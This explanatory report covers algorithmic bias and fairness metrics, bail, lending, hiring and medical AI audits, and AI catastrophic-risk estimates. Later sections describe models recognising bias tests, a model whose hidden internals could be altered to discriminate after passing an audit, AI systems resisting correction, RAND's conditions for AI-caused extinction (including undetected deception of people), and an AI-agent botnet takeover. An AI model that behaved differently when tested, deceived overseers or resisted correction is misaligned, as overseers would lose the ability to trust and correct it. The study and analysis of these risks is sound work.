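Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected version that was much fairer and more accurate, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Researchers have also built tools to check for bad labels before anyone trains a program on them. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that one such tool, AEquity, could identify the least biased of three candidate labels from the records of 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available.

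Doctors have also reconsidered formulas that explicitly use race. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that a panel of the American Thoracic Society advised in 2023 against considering race in lung tests, after lung disease had gone undiagnosed in many Black patients. A similar change would not have fixed the cost program, which could disadvantage Black patients without using race.

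### A score in the wrong setting

A program that works well in one setting can discriminate in another. American courts use risk scores that estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes that federal officials developed one such score to improve supervision after conviction, where a high score can bring a person more support. In sentencing, a high score can bring a harsher penalty. If a judge used the same score, unchanged, for sentencing, a group with more mistaken high scores would receive undeserved punishment instead of unneeded help.

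A program may also be used on a different population from the one it learned from, as when a hospital buys one trained on patients of a different age or background. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in tests on emergency patients, language models performed better under such changes than conventional machine learning did. But checks for bias must also suit the population, since an American test for racial bias would not detect caste bias in India.

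### Why a score cannot be fair by every measure

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused a risk score called COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as comparable white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right, because they were using different measures of fairness:

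- **Calibration** means that a score has the same meaning in each group. If 60% of white defendants with a score of 7 reoffend, then 60% of Black defendants with a score of 7 do too.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the program flags as high-risk.
- The **false negative rate** is the share of people who do reoffend but whom the program does not flag.

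When a program either flags a person or doesn't, calibration requires the same share of flags to be correct in each group. Chouldechova proved that if this share is equal but the groups have different base rates (the proportion of each group that actually reoffends), the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across groups.

In the invented example below, 80% of flags are correct in both groups, and the program misses 20% of true cases in both.

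| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True cases (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| True cases missed | 100 | 40 |
| True cases flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| People who are not true cases | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500, or 20% | 40 of 800, or 5% |

An innocent person in group A is four times as likely to get a wrong flag. Group A has more true cases, so the program flags more people in it. One flag in five is wrong in either group, but in group A the wrong flags fall on a smaller number of innocent people. Chouldechova gives the general relationship, with p as the base rate and c as the share of flags that are correct:

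false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − c)/c × (1 − false negative rate)

Equalising the false positive rates would mean either missing more true cases or making flags more reliable in one group than in the other. To bring group A's rate down to 5%, the program could make only 25 wrong flags. If 80% of flags still had to be correct, it could make only 125 flags in total, and would miss 400 of the 500 true cases. A better program might still catch 400 true cases with only 25 wrong flags, but then 94% of flags would be correct in group A and 80% in group B.

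Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for numerical scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the score predicts perfectly, a calibrated score cannot have equal averages across groups both for people who reoffend and for people who do not.

In the COMPAS data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Because of this gap, error rates had to differ somewhat if high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups. This does not show that using COMPAS was fair, because courts know only about offences that come to light. If the police watch one group more closely, its recorded base rate will be too high, and a score can be calibrated to those records but not to what people did.

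Which measure matters most depends on the decision. When a court decides whom to detain before trial, a false positive puts an innocent person in jail. When a hospital decides whom to offer extra care, a false negative leaves a sick person without help.

### A lender that ignored race and sex

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues had unusually good access to a lender's data for *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025). They examined 79,251 personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019. Software decided on approval and interest rates without human intervention and, as the law requires, did not use race or sex.

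They reasoned that if the interest rates matched borrowers' risk, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women returned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. Relative to their actual risk, Black borrowers paid too little and women paid too much.

The likely cause was poor calibration. When Coots and colleagues built a model from the same information the lender used, it underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default and overestimated women's. Adding race and sex to the model corrected both errors, but American law forbids lenders to use that information. The correction would have raised Black borrowers' average interest rate by 0.8 percentage points and cut their approval rate by 3 percentage points. People who want a score to mean the same for everyone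 would therefore favor the correction, while people who want lenders to ignore race would oppose it.

The researchers had to infer borrowers' race and sex from names and addresses, and they could not examine the lender's own risk scores. Their test also cannot detect unfair refusals, because refused loans produce no profit to compare.

### Audits of language models

Language models can pick up prejudices from the human writing they learn from. Researchers usually measure the bias that remains after training by giving a model identical applications under different names, a method borrowed from studies of human employers.

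In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 models decide whether to call back fictitious applicants for real American jobs. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in whether their names were typical of Black or white Americans. GPT-3.5, from 2023, called back applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often, compared with a gap of 1.6 points in an earlier experiment with real employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and most favoured women over men. Preferring a Black or female applicant with identical qualifications is also bias, so developers may have overcorrected. The trend over time is less certain, however, because GPT-3.5 was the only model from 2023.

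Newer models did better still in Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026). The researchers sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. The candidate listed first gained about a tenth of a position in the ranking, an effect roughly as large as any difference between groups, or larger.

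When asked what an obvious test was for, the models said it was a check for fairness or bias 89% of the time, so their good behaviour on those tests is weak evidence that they are unbiased. But Vohra and Ravikiran also disguised some tests by varying the applicants' qualifications. In those tests, the models mentioned fairness only 2% of the time and still showed no significant bias.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) extended such tests to caste. Using 210 résumés and four models, it found little or no bias based on names associated with race, ethnicity or India's protected castes.

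These results for names are encouraging, but a name is a weak signal. An employer's software may also respond to dialect, to career gaps or to graduation dates that reveal an applicant's age.

Medical audits, which usually state the patient's characteristics outright, are less reassuring. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 versions of the patient's background. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that the models sometimes changed their recommendations when only the background differed. For example, they suggested advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

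*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* covers 123,552 answers by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 286 diagnostic puzzles. With simple instructions, the models' accuracy differed significantly by race or sex in ten comparisons. When the researchers told the models to reason step by step, no significant differences remained, although overall accuracy hardly changed. Adding this instruction would be an easy improvement if it also works on real patients.

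Some differences are too small to matter much for one patient. In 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated women's outlook 0.043 points better than men's on a five-point scale, according to *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*. GPT-5.4 showed no difference by sex. Unlike a difference in job offers for identical résumés, a difference in medical advice is not always bias, because a doctor may have good reason to take sex into account.

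### When someone discriminates on purpose

Some automated discrimination is deliberate, which makes it misuse rather than malfunction. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a lawsuit in which the US government alleged that it had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. Such a simple rule can be written without AI, and investigators who find one have good evidence of intent.

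Deliberate bias inside a language model could be much harder to find. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave an open-weight model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model treated Black and white names equally, but its internal calculations still carried information about race. By amplifying that information at certain points, the researchers could reverse nearly all the decisions in some groups. Changing the instructions or retraining the model slightly could also make it discriminate. A dishonest lender could therefore pass an audit with the original model and then use an altered one.

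An honest employer wants to know whether its hiring system is accidentally biased, so it will usually cooperate with auditors. If the employer is dishonest, auditors need records of the decisions that real applicants received.

### One program at many employers

A biased program can shut people out of more companies than a biased recruiter can, because many employers may use the same program. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to the same five employers, and every employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the employers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject a given person is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 3,000, so probably nobody is rejected by all five. If all five use the same program and it makes the same mistakes each time, they all reject the same 200 people.

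The employers make 1,000 wrong rejections in either case, but with the shared program the rejections all fall on the same people, who cannot find a job by trying elsewhere. If the program wrongly rejects 30% of qualified people from some group, every employer rejects the same 300 in every 1,000 of them. If the employers' mistakes were independent, only two or three in every 1,000 would be rejected everywhere. No single employer's error rate would reveal this societal harm. An advantage of a shared program is that its maker can correct it for every employer at once.

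The parties in *Mobley v. Workday*, the first lawsuit of its kind to challenge AI screening software broadly, dispute, among other things, how far this happens in practice. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections. According to court documents cited by Duffy, Mobley sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. Four other applicants have joined the suit.

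The plaintiffs say Workday's tools learned from past hiring data and apply the same logic across employers, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. They don't have to prove that Workday meant to discriminate, only that its tools caused unjustified differences between groups. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let most of the claims proceed. One of these is that the software uses gaps in employment as a sign of disability or illness, according to CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*. The plaintiffs then asked to represent potentially millions of applicants.

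Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had already joined to claim age discrimination. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers make the decisions and that each chooses whether to switch on the three disputed features and how to configure them. If so, the same person might do badly at one employer and well at another, unlike in the example above.

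Workday also says that applicants described the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. These accounts cannot show whether the features changed anyone's chances. A useful comparison would need rejection rates by age, race, sex and disability at both sets of employers, and the data that Workday handed over do not include age. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated. Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

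## Whether AI can make decisions fairer and safer

A biased program may still be fairer than the people it replaces. To find out, researchers have to compare its mistakes with people's mistakes in the same kind of case, and they have done this most thoroughly for bail decisions.

After an arrest, an American judge decides, often within minutes, whether the defendant can wait for trial at home. The decision depends largely on predicting whether the defendant will miss court or commit a crime. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before trial. Nobody can know whether he would have come to court without bail. Judges have a reason to be too strict, because people can see the mistake when a released defendant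 commits a crime but not when a jailed defendant would have been harmless.

### The bail study

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tested whether a program could predict defendants' behaviour better than New York City's judges. They trained it on past cases to estimate risk from information such as the current charge and criminal record. The judges did badly with the riskiest defendants, releasing nearly half of the 1% whom the program rated most likely to miss court. Of those released, 56% did not appear.

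Comparing the program with the judges fairly is hard because outcomes are known only for people whom judges released. Suppose the program would release a man whom a judge jailed. His records resemble those of defendants who behaved well after release, but the judge may have noticed something in court that the records leave out, such as a threat to a witness. If the researchers assumed that he would have behaved like those defendants, they could overrate the program.

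They dealt with this by using differences between judges. Courts assigned cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could start with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes they knew, and let the program pick which of them to jail until it was as strict as a strict judge. In this invented example, each judge sees 100 defendants:

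| Who decides | Jailed | Released | Released people who miss court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 10 | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 20 | 80 | 16 |
| Lenient judge, then the program jails the 10 riskiest of those released | 20 | 80 | 12 |

The strict judge jails ten more people than the lenient one and prevents two missed court dates, while the program also jails ten more and prevents six. This comparison doesn't require guessing how a jailed person would have behaved. In the real data, strict judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk rather than starting with the riskiest. If they had followed the program's ranking, they could have reduced crime by the same amount while jailing about half as many extra people.

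The researchers also simulated letting the program make the decisions, and found that it could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" in the main calculation meant failing to appear in court, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law, but violent crime also fell in the simulations. These results are less certain than the comparison between judges because they rely on estimates of how jailed people would have behaved if released.

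The city could also have reduced racial disparities while making these gains. Making a policy fairer often means giving up some of its other benefits, but here the judges' predictions were inaccurate enough that better ones could improve both. If a better ranking lets a city release 40 of every 100 people it now jails, officials can choose a policy that narrows the racial gap and still prevents as much crime as before.

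Judges may have been pursuing aims the program ignored, such as sparing a defendant who would lose a job. Kleinberg and colleagues tried to allow for this by looking separately at violent crime and racial inequality. A later analysis by Ashesh Rambachan instead tested whether judges were consistent. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* reports that Rambachan examined 758,027 New York decisions and found that at least 32% of judges decided in ways that did not fit economists' standard model of a rational decision-maker. Unusual priorities are therefore a poor explanation for the decisions of at least those judges.

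### What judges did with the advice

In most courts that use risk scores, the judge sees the score and can overrule it. Overruling it may improve the decision if the judge knows something the score doesn't reflect, or make it worse if the judge is guessing.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that judges in a large mid-Atlantic city usually made worse decisions when they overruled a program's recommendations about whom to release. The study compared each judge with the program at the same release rate, so that judges did not look worse just for being lenient. When judges overruled the program, 90% of them did worse than the program would have, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overruled it at random. On average, overruling raised the rate of misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) among people released by 2.4 percentage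 points.

The other 10% of judges beat the program in both accuracy and fairness. They were similar to their colleagues in years of experience and political affiliation, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money when deciding whether to set bail, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk people after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Forbidding judges to overrule the program would therefore prevent many bad decisions, but also some of the best ones.

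Virginia's courts gained little from the risk scores they introduced for sentencing in the early 2000s. The state hoped to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that the scores influenced judges' decisions. People just below the cut-off for a lenient recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed fewer than half of the lenient recommendations. The paper's 2024 version concludes that the scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

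The judges had a reason for some of this. Young people reoffend more often, so they get high scores, but judges tend to treat youth as grounds for mercy. If the judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of imprisonment would have risen by 15 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones, but with the judges' discretion it rose by 4. Stevenson and Doleac argue that researchers may mistake such mercy for bad prediction, and that the bail study may therefore overstate what a program can add. This is a good objection, but mercy probably explains only part of the gains, because bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city were supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct, and Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they examined age groups separately.

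Advice can also change a judge's decisions without providing new information. Judges in Kentucky already had access to risk ratings when, in June 2011, a new law began recommending release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Just before the change, 90% of cases fell into those two groups, but judges released only 32% of these defendants without money bail. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) estimates that the recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common for defendants near the cut-off. This is probably because judges who followed the recommendation could share the blame with the legislature if something went wrong.

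In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) found that the recommendation raised lenient bail decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants, even though judges had treated the two groups similarly before. Most of the difference arose because judges in areas with more Black defendants responded less to it. An audit of the scoring formula would not have revealed this, since people with the same score received the same recommendation.

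### A job interview and a knee X-ray

An employer can use AI to collect information and leave the decision to people. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this with a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. The company randomly assigned eligible applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed each applicant's interview and standardised test and decided whom to hire. The main results compare 53,660 applications assigned directly to either a human or an AI interviewer (*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, 2026).

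Of the applicants interviewed by AI, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by people, although the company's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. More offers could mean lower standards, so outcomes after the offer are more informative. Applicants in the AI group were 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. The revised paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), adds that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. The researchers think the AI helped because it asked about the required topics more consistently, which gave recruiters better evidence.

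The evidence on fairness is weaker. In a survey, 3.30% of applicants interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by people. The survey measured perceptions, and Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone* says there was no evidence that the human recruiters had discriminated. But applicants who expect unfair treatment may say less, so the perception can still affect who gets hired.

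The AI interviews also had drawbacks. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected 7% of the interviews. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended. Random assignment makes the results more trustworthy than most evidence on hiring software, but the study covered entry-level jobs, and people made every hiring decision.

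AI has helped researchers find a bias in how doctors grade knee arthritis from X-rays. Doctors use a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients, even when their X-rays get the same grade. Doctors could conclude that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress, and be less likely to offer surgery.

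In 2021, researchers tested another explanation, that the grading scale missed something in the knee. They used X-rays from 4,172 American patients and trained a program to predict how much pain each patient reported, instead of the grade a doctor would give. On the study's pain scale, Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than others. Comparing patients with the same standard grade reduced this gap by 9%, whereas comparing patients with the same score from the program reduced it by 43%. Much of the unexplained pain therefore had visible causes in the knee.

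The choice of training label made this possible. A program trained to predict doctors' grades would have reproduced what the doctors missed, much as the hospital software that predicted cost reproduced unequal access to care. Training on a diverse group of patients also helped. The program explained less of the gap when the researchers trained it without Black patients.

If doctors used the program's score to judge severity, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery would rise from 11% to 22%. That figure comes from a simulation, and the researchers did not test whether the extra operations would help. They also could not tell which features of the X-rays the program used. More than half of the gap remained, and UNC School of Medicine's *Drs. Amanda Nelson, Kelli Allen Comment on a Study* mentions wider causes of pain, such as stress from racism, that a better X-ray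 score cannot treat.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud detector

Amsterdam tried to build a fair system from the start but failed, as MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported in 2025. The city wanted a program called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, so that fewer honest people would be investigated. The city's developers left out nationality and sex, chose a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect, and consulted outside experts.

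In early tests, the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The developers corrected this by changing how much weight the model gave to past cases during training. The city then tried it on real applications in 2023, with human investigators still deciding what to do about each flagged case. The city abandoned the model after it wrongly flagged Dutch people and women too often in this trial. It had also flagged more applicants than caseworkers did, and was no better at finding applications with real problems.

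The correction had worked on old data, but new applicants differed enough that another bias appeared. A city that had relied on the early tests would have adopted an unfair system believing it was fair. Amsterdam's pilot prevented that because officials had decided what to measure, checked the results on live cases and were willing to stop. The caseworkers' own record was just as important, because without it the city could not have known that the model was no improvement.

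### Cancer screening and hurricane forecasts

AI can make people safer by finding software flaws before criminals do or by talking people out of conspiracy theories, but the benefits are easier to measure when researchers can soon check a prediction against a clear outcome, as in breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each breast X-ray. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to this method or to one in which AI rated the risk first. In the AI group, one radiologist read most of the lower-risk images and two read the riskiest, with the AI marking suspicious areas. Radiologists still decided which women to call back for more tests.

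Screening with AI found 81% of the cancers, compared with 74% without it, and reduced the number of readings by 44%. The rate of false alarms hardly changed. Some cancers found at screening would never have harmed the patient, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and which are often aggressive. The final results, which The Lancet published in January 2026, show 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That difference is small enough to be chance, so the trial shows that the AI method was no worse on this measure. The trial was too short to show whether fewer women died.

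Storm forecasts can be checked even sooner. The meteorologist Michael Lowry compared hurricane forecasts up to 6 September in the 2026 season and found that Google DeepMind's AI model had predicted storms' paths more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. The advantage reached 30% for forecasts five days ahead, and the model predicted storms' strength about as well as the centre did. Agence France-Presse reported in November that the centre counts the model among its best tools but that people still make the final forecasts. Officials also have to decide whom to evacuate, which depends on the storm's path, roads, hospitals and how many people will obey.

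Storm forecasts are easier to check than almost any decision about people. Within days everyone can see whether a hurricane arrived, and the forecast does not change its course. A bail decision can remove part of the evidence needed to check it, because a jailed person has no chance to miss court. Similarly, an employer rarely learns how well a rejected applicant would have worked. Organisations that use AI for such decisions need to create the missing evidence deliberately, for example by assigning some cases at random, as the Philippine recruiter did.

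Good evidence is also useless if it is about the wrong outcome, as it was for the hospital software. A program with the right aim can still fail if the people it advises ignore it, as in Virginia, or if the cases change after launch, as in Amsterdam. Showing whether a program will improve decisions therefore requires a trial that includes the people who will use it, and continued measurement after the trial ends.

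### Whether an accurate decision is a legitimate one

Some people would object to being scored even if the scores were accurate. One defendant, whose risk assessment helped keep him in jail, told The Intercept (2020), "I felt like I was being convicted before even being convicted." The assessment had compared him with other people who shared some of his characteristics, so although he could dispute a false statement about himself, he had no way to respond to what those people had done.

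A judge who jails someone is supposed to give reasons and take responsibility for them. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice* warns that courts could lose transparency and impartiality if they rely on models too complex for their users to understand. On this view, greater accuracy may not give a program the right to decide, just as being well informed would not give a stranger the right to sentence someone.

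Defenders of risk scores reply that judges also predict from experience with other people, and that a written rule is easier to audit than a judge's reasoning. The formula Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013 had 12 questions. A defendant would score 13 points for having a pending case (7), living in the area for less than a year (2), earlier convictions for minor offences (2) and a history of drug abuse (2). That was a moderate risk, so the state would recommend release without money bail. If the same defendant also could not show a means of support, the score would rise to 14, a high risk, and the state would no longer recommend release without money bail.

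A lawyer can see from this table that poverty made the difference, and voters can ask their legislators to remove the question. If a judge had a bad feeling about a poor defendant, nobody could show that poverty was the reason. Human decisions can also lack legitimacy. *Judging Risk* describes how a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against the bail system in Harris County, Texas, partly because individual judges' decisions were arbitrary in practice.

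This reply works only if people can see the rule. COMPAS, the commercial score at the centre of the dispute over fairness measures, uses more than 130 undisclosed variables, according to *Psychological AI*. Outsiders can still test it by examining its results, as ProPublica did, but a defendant cannot check whether it made a mistake in a particular case. Kentucky's formula was simple and published, but judges were told only whether the risk was low, moderate or high, so they may not have known what the rating was based on.

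Accuracy and openness may also conflict. The program in the bail study could combine details in ways that a table of 12 questions cannot, which may partly explain why it predicted so well. *Behavioral Biases and Judicial Decision-Making in Brazil* discusses periodic audits and a right to an explanation as possible safeguards. An audit can show that a complex program treats groups equally, but an individual needs to know which facts counted against them and how to challenge those facts.

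The case for risk scores is therefore strongest where they help a person get out of jail or receive more care, and where someone accountable can hear an appeal. It is weaker where a score can lead to punishment or suspicion. Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients opposed Smart Check before the pilot had shown any bias. Its members doubted that the city should use such a system to look for fraud among them at all, so a fairer model would not have resolved their objection.

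## Whether misinformation, bias and cyberattacks could grow into an existential threat

People cannot recover from an existential catastrophe, so whether misinformation, bias or cyberattacks could cause one depends on both how much damage they did and whether people could still repair it. Amsterdam's fraud detector was a recoverable failure, because the city could abandon it as soon as the pilot went badly.

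| | Misinformation | Cyberattacks | Bias | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes it? | Propagandists, pranksters, and chatbots that make mistakes | Criminals, spies and activists; sometimes AI agents nobody told to attack | Developers and organisations that choose the data, the label and the use | An AI system with the wrong aim, and the people who gave it access |
| Is it intended? | Sometimes | Usually | Rarely | Not by the system's makers |
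| How does damage spread? | Through large audiences and trusted sources | Through shared software, stolen passwords and connected networks | Through many organisations using the same program | Through copies of the system and the computers, money and access it gains |
| What limits it? | People's attention, firm opinions and corrections | Patches, separate networks and differences between systems | Audits, appeals and lawsuits | Oversight, restricted access, shutdown, and the system's need for human maintenance |
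| Can people undo it? | Mostly, though trust may return slowly | They can restore systems but cannot recall stolen data | They can withdraw the program but cannot give back lost years | Perhaps not, if the system resists correction |

Misinformation, bias or a cyberattack would become an existential threat only if it led to something permanent, such as loss of control over AI or a dictatorship that nobody could remove. Loss of control differs from the other harms because it can take away people's ability to repair the damage.

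*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* breaks such routes into stages so people can assess each stage and design safeguards for it. This is useful because a route can be no more likely than its least likely stage.

### What 272 experts estimated

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study with 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

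The experts assessed 24 risks over the five years to late 2030, each rating only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would carry on as before, then assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the risks most relevant here.

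| Risk | Carrying on as before (95% interval) | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5% to 10% |
| Discrimination | Above 5% | 5% to 10% |

These probabilities cover more than existential catastrophe. The top level of harm included an "existential threat to humanity", but also any outcome that killed more than a million people or cost at least $100 billion. Spread over five years, that is $20 billion a year, and one expert argued that cyberattacks involving AI already cost more. If so, ordinary crime could add up to a "catastrophe" without any single disaster. Another expert pointed out that a year of unemployment for a million software engineers earning $100,000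 each would also reach the threshold, even if society as a whole were flourishing.

The categories are also broader or narrower than their names suggest. "Weapons and cyberattacks" combines hacking with autonomous, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so nobody can tell how much of the 21.0% is due to hacking. "False information" covers only falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently. Deliberate disinformation and the loss of a shared sense of reality are separate categories.

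"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. A biological weapon designed with AI could therefore count under this heading and under "weapons and cyberattacks". Adding the two probabilities would count some disasters twice, and the researchers warned against combining the figures at all, according to a press release from MIT's Sloan School of Management.

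An average can also hide strong disagreement. If four experts gave a risk a 5% chance of catastrophe and a fifth gave it 85%, the average would be 21%, a figure none of them gave. Saeri and colleagues found that experts differed sharply on how likely catastrophic outcomes were. The intervals in the table show how precisely the study measured the average opinion, not how accurate that opinion is.

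Forecasting tournaments that asked about 800 million deaths instead of one million produced much lower estimates for 2030, from 0.01% to 0.35%. The highest is about a sixtieth of the Delphi figure for weapons and cyberattacks. The threshold probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because different people answered. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to join a study of its risks. Neither threshold amounts to extinction, since 800 million people are about a tenth of humanity.

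The study is more useful for comparing risks than for estimating the chance of extinction. On average, the experts rated the expected severity of false information at 3.44 on the five-point scale, close to the 3.49 for weapons and cyberattacks, but they gave it a much lower chance of causing catastrophe. They apparently thought it was more likely to do serious harm than extreme harm. When all 272 experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other risk, and 22.1% included disinformation and influence. They considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and developers and governments the most responsible for reducing the risks.

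### What killing everyone would require

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examined how AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. The researchers found that extinction would be very hard to bring about, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the world, but they could not rule it out.

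They doubted that even a nuclear war using every existing warhead would kill everyone. According to the Los Angeles Times, they also concluded that AI could not currently cause a nuclear launch, because command systems have strict safeguards. That could change if governments made AI part of the decision to launch, or if an AI system gained unauthorised access.

In RAND's disease scenario, people, not an autonomous AI, create a new pathogen in a laboratory and release it in several places. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people alive. To cause extinction, the attackers would also have to find the survivors or make it impossible for them to live.

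An AI system would need four things to cause extinction, according to RAND:

- the aim of doing so
- control of important physical systems
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it without being detected
- the ability to keep running without human maintenance

In this account, hacking could give an AI control of physical systems, and skill at deception would help it recruit people. Cyberattacks and misinformation are therefore possible means to extinction, but neither gives an AI the aim of causing extinction or the ability to operate without people, and bias provides none of these four things.

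Existential threats include more than extinction, though. An AI system or a dictator that permanently took power from humanity would not need to hunt down survivors, and might need people alive to work.

### Cyberattacks: a captured internet, a blackout and an escape

In September 2026, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet. He had in mind a botnet, a network of computers that an outsider controls through malicious software. Each captured computer can search for others to capture. If their number doubled every hour, one computer would become more than a million in 20 hours.

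Growth like this stops when the attacker runs out of computers with a flaw it can exploit. Some experts told the Associated Press that bots taking over the whole internet was far-fetched because the internet is so divided. Phones, home routers, bank servers and factory controllers run different software, and an attack that works on one often fails on the rest.

AI weakens the protection that software diversity provides but doesn't remove it. If ten kinds of software each ran a tenth of the world's computers, an attacker with one exploit could reach at most 10% of them, while an AI swarm that found an exploit for each kind could in principle reach them all. Claude Mythos Preview has already found flaws in every major operating system. But many flaws can be exploited only if the attacker can already reach the computer or its user makes a mistake, and defenders would start patching and disconnecting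 machines once they noticed the attack.

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risks, is more dismissive of AI doomsday scenarios in general. He calls them "sci-fi" and says they help AI companies recruit certain kinds of people. He may be right about the recruiting, but a company's motive for warning about an attack doesn't show whether the attack would work.

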